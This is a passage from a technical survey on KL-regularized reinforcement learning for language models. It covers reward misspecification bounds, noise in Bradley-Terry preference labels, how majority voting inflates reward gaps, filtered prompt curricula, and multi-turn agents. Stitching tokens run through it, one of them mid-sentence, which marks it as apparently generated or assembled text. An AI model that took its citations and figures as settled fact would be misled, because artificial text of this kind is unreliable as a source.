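Coefficients for the two directions are also on different scales. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a coefficient of 1 worked best for forward KL and 0.001 for reverse KL. Since 0.001 was the smallest value tested, an even weaker reverse penalty might have done better. Unlike the penalty in J, the penalty in these experiments applied only to changes on old maths prompts while the model trained on chat.

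### A true reward that no model in the class can represent

Under realizability, the learner's error can shrink to zero with enough data, but a neural reward model may never represent human preferences exactly, no matter how many labels it is trained on.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, measure the problem with a number zeta. They take the function in the class that comes closest to the true reward and define zeta as its largest error on any response to any prompt. They then add zeta to the exploration bonus in KL-UCB, so that the estimate remains optimistic. Regret is at most of order

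(1/beta) [d log(NT) + T zeta^2].

The new term grows in proportion to the number of rounds. It adds up to about zeta^2/beta per round. With zeta = 0.05, that is 0.025 for beta = 0.1 and 0.25 for beta = 0.01.

The bound also implies that the fast rate can appear only if zeta is smaller than beta. Ignoring logarithms of T, the logarithmic bound becomes smaller than the square-root bound after about d log N/beta^2 rounds, and the misspecification term dominates after about d log N/zeta^2 rounds. With beta = 0.001, the best reward function in the class would have to be accurate to within 0.001 on every possible response.

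This condition may be too strict. A reward model that is accurate on ordinary answers but badly wrong about gibberish has a large zeta, even if the policy never writes gibberish. Hong and colleagues leave open whether the loss depends only on errors on the policy's own responses. Their theorem uses numerical ratings, and they leave preference labels and occasional very large reward errors to future work.

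By contrast, the assumption that the class is finite only shortens the proofs, and dropping it changes only logarithmic factors.

### What a label measures

Under the Bradley-Terry model, every label is a noisy measurement of the same reward function. Melo and colleagues report that human labellers agree 60% to 75% of the time, which is consistent with this assumption. Two labellers with the same reward function and independent Bradley-Terry noise would agree 60% of the time if the reward gap between the two responses were about 1.0, and 75% of the time if it were about 1.8. To separate noise from real disagreement, researchers would have to ask the same people to judge the same pairs repeatedly.

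When labellers have different preferences, the fitted reward gap can differ from the average of their individual gaps. Suppose half the labellers prefer response A to B with a reward gap of 3, and the other half prefer B to A with a gap of 1. A then wins 61% of comparisons, which implies a gap of 0.45 in favour of A, while the average of the two groups' gaps is 1. The fitted reward understates the strong preference because win probabilities cannot exceed 100%. With more than two responses, there may be no reward function that fits such a mixture of preferences, in which case the theory of general preferences applies.

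According to *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of RLHF, current systems combine people's labels by majority vote or weighted average. Suppose three people judge each pair independently, and each picks the better response with probability 0.731, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1 in the Bradley-Terry model. The majority then picks the better response 82% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.53. Training on majority votes therefore exaggerates the reward gap by about half in this example, which has the same effect on the Gibbs policy as lowering beta from 0.5 to about 0.33. The learner still ranks the responses correctly, but its policy moves further from the starting model than the developer intended.

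Comparisons might measure regret, meaning how far an answer falls short of the best alternative, rather than reward. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that people judge an answer against what could have happened instead. When people read an unfinished chain of reasoning, they also imagine how it will continue.

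This reinterpretation changes little when labellers compare complete answers to the same prompt. The best alternative is the same for both answers, so its value cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one score from the other. It matters more when labellers compare partial answers, because their judgement then depends on which continuation they expect.

### Filtered prompts and curricula

The theory assumes that prompts are drawn independently from one distribution, but developers select them. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) removes prompts that the fine-tuned model consistently answers correctly and sorts the rest by difficulty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps only the general agent tasks with at least one success in 100 attempts, which leaves 4,417.

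Zhao and colleagues' proof of the regret bound for KL-UCB also works when a curriculum chooses the prompts, because the eluder dimension already allows for the worst sequence of prompts. The greedy bound without the eluder dimension, however, requires independent prompts.

Filtering limits how many of users' prompts these guarantees cover. If 60% of users' prompts are of an easy kind the filter removed, a bound on the training loss directly covers only the other 40%. The model may still do well on the easy prompts, but it can also get worse at them. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports that training on one type of task led to severe regressions on other benchmarks, while training on all 21 environments together gave stable gains.

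Removing tasks that the model never solves also improves coverage on the remaining tasks. A task with a one-in-a-million success rate has only about a 0.01% chance of passing the 100-attempt filter. Ordinary sampling may then provide enough exploration for training, but only because developers have removed the problems that most need deliberate exploration.

The choice of data may matter more than the choice of algorithm. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses a standard optimization method and attributes essentially all of its gains to better and more varied tasks and environments. The bandit theory takes the prompt distribution as given, so it does not explain such gains.

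### Agents that act over several turns

Treating a whole response as one action is exact when the model answers a prompt in a single turn, because the KL divergence for the response equals the sum of the average divergences at each token, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Generating token by token makes the Gibbs policy hard to compute but does not change the number of labels needed.

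Agents are different because their actions affect what they see next. In the software engineering stage of *Nemotron 3 Super*, the model works in a code repository over many turns, and tests then determine whether it gets the reward. The model chooses its commands but doesn't control their results.

The single-action formula can go wrong when those results are random. Suppose an agent can choose a safe action with reward 0.5 or a gamble that gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. The reference policy chooses each half the time, and beta = 0.1. Both choices have the same average reward, so the optimal policy is to keep choosing each half the time. If a learner applies rejection sampling to whole trajectories, it keeps the winning gambles and discards most of the safe choices, so 98.7% of the remaining trajectories are gambles. A model that imitates them learns to gamble, even though it cannot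 control whether a gamble succeeds.

Theorems for problems with H steps avoid this mistake by using long-run average values, but their bounds are larger. The search examples in the fine-tuning data for *Nemotron 3 Super* average 12 tool calls. With H = 12, Zhao and colleagues' bound gains a factor of 144, in addition to the growth in the eluder dimension. The misspecification term in Hong and colleagues' bound gains a factor of H^3, or 1,728, partly because the total reward can reach 12 instead of 1.

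Developers can restore something like the bandit model by training on one turn at a time. *Nemotron 3 Super* does this with PivotRL, which selects turns from expert demonstrations where the policy is uncertain what to do next and rewards actions similar to the expert's. The history so far is the context, and the next turn is the action. This avoids running complete tasks, but the contexts come from the expert's trajectories, so they may not include the situations that the model's own mistakes create.
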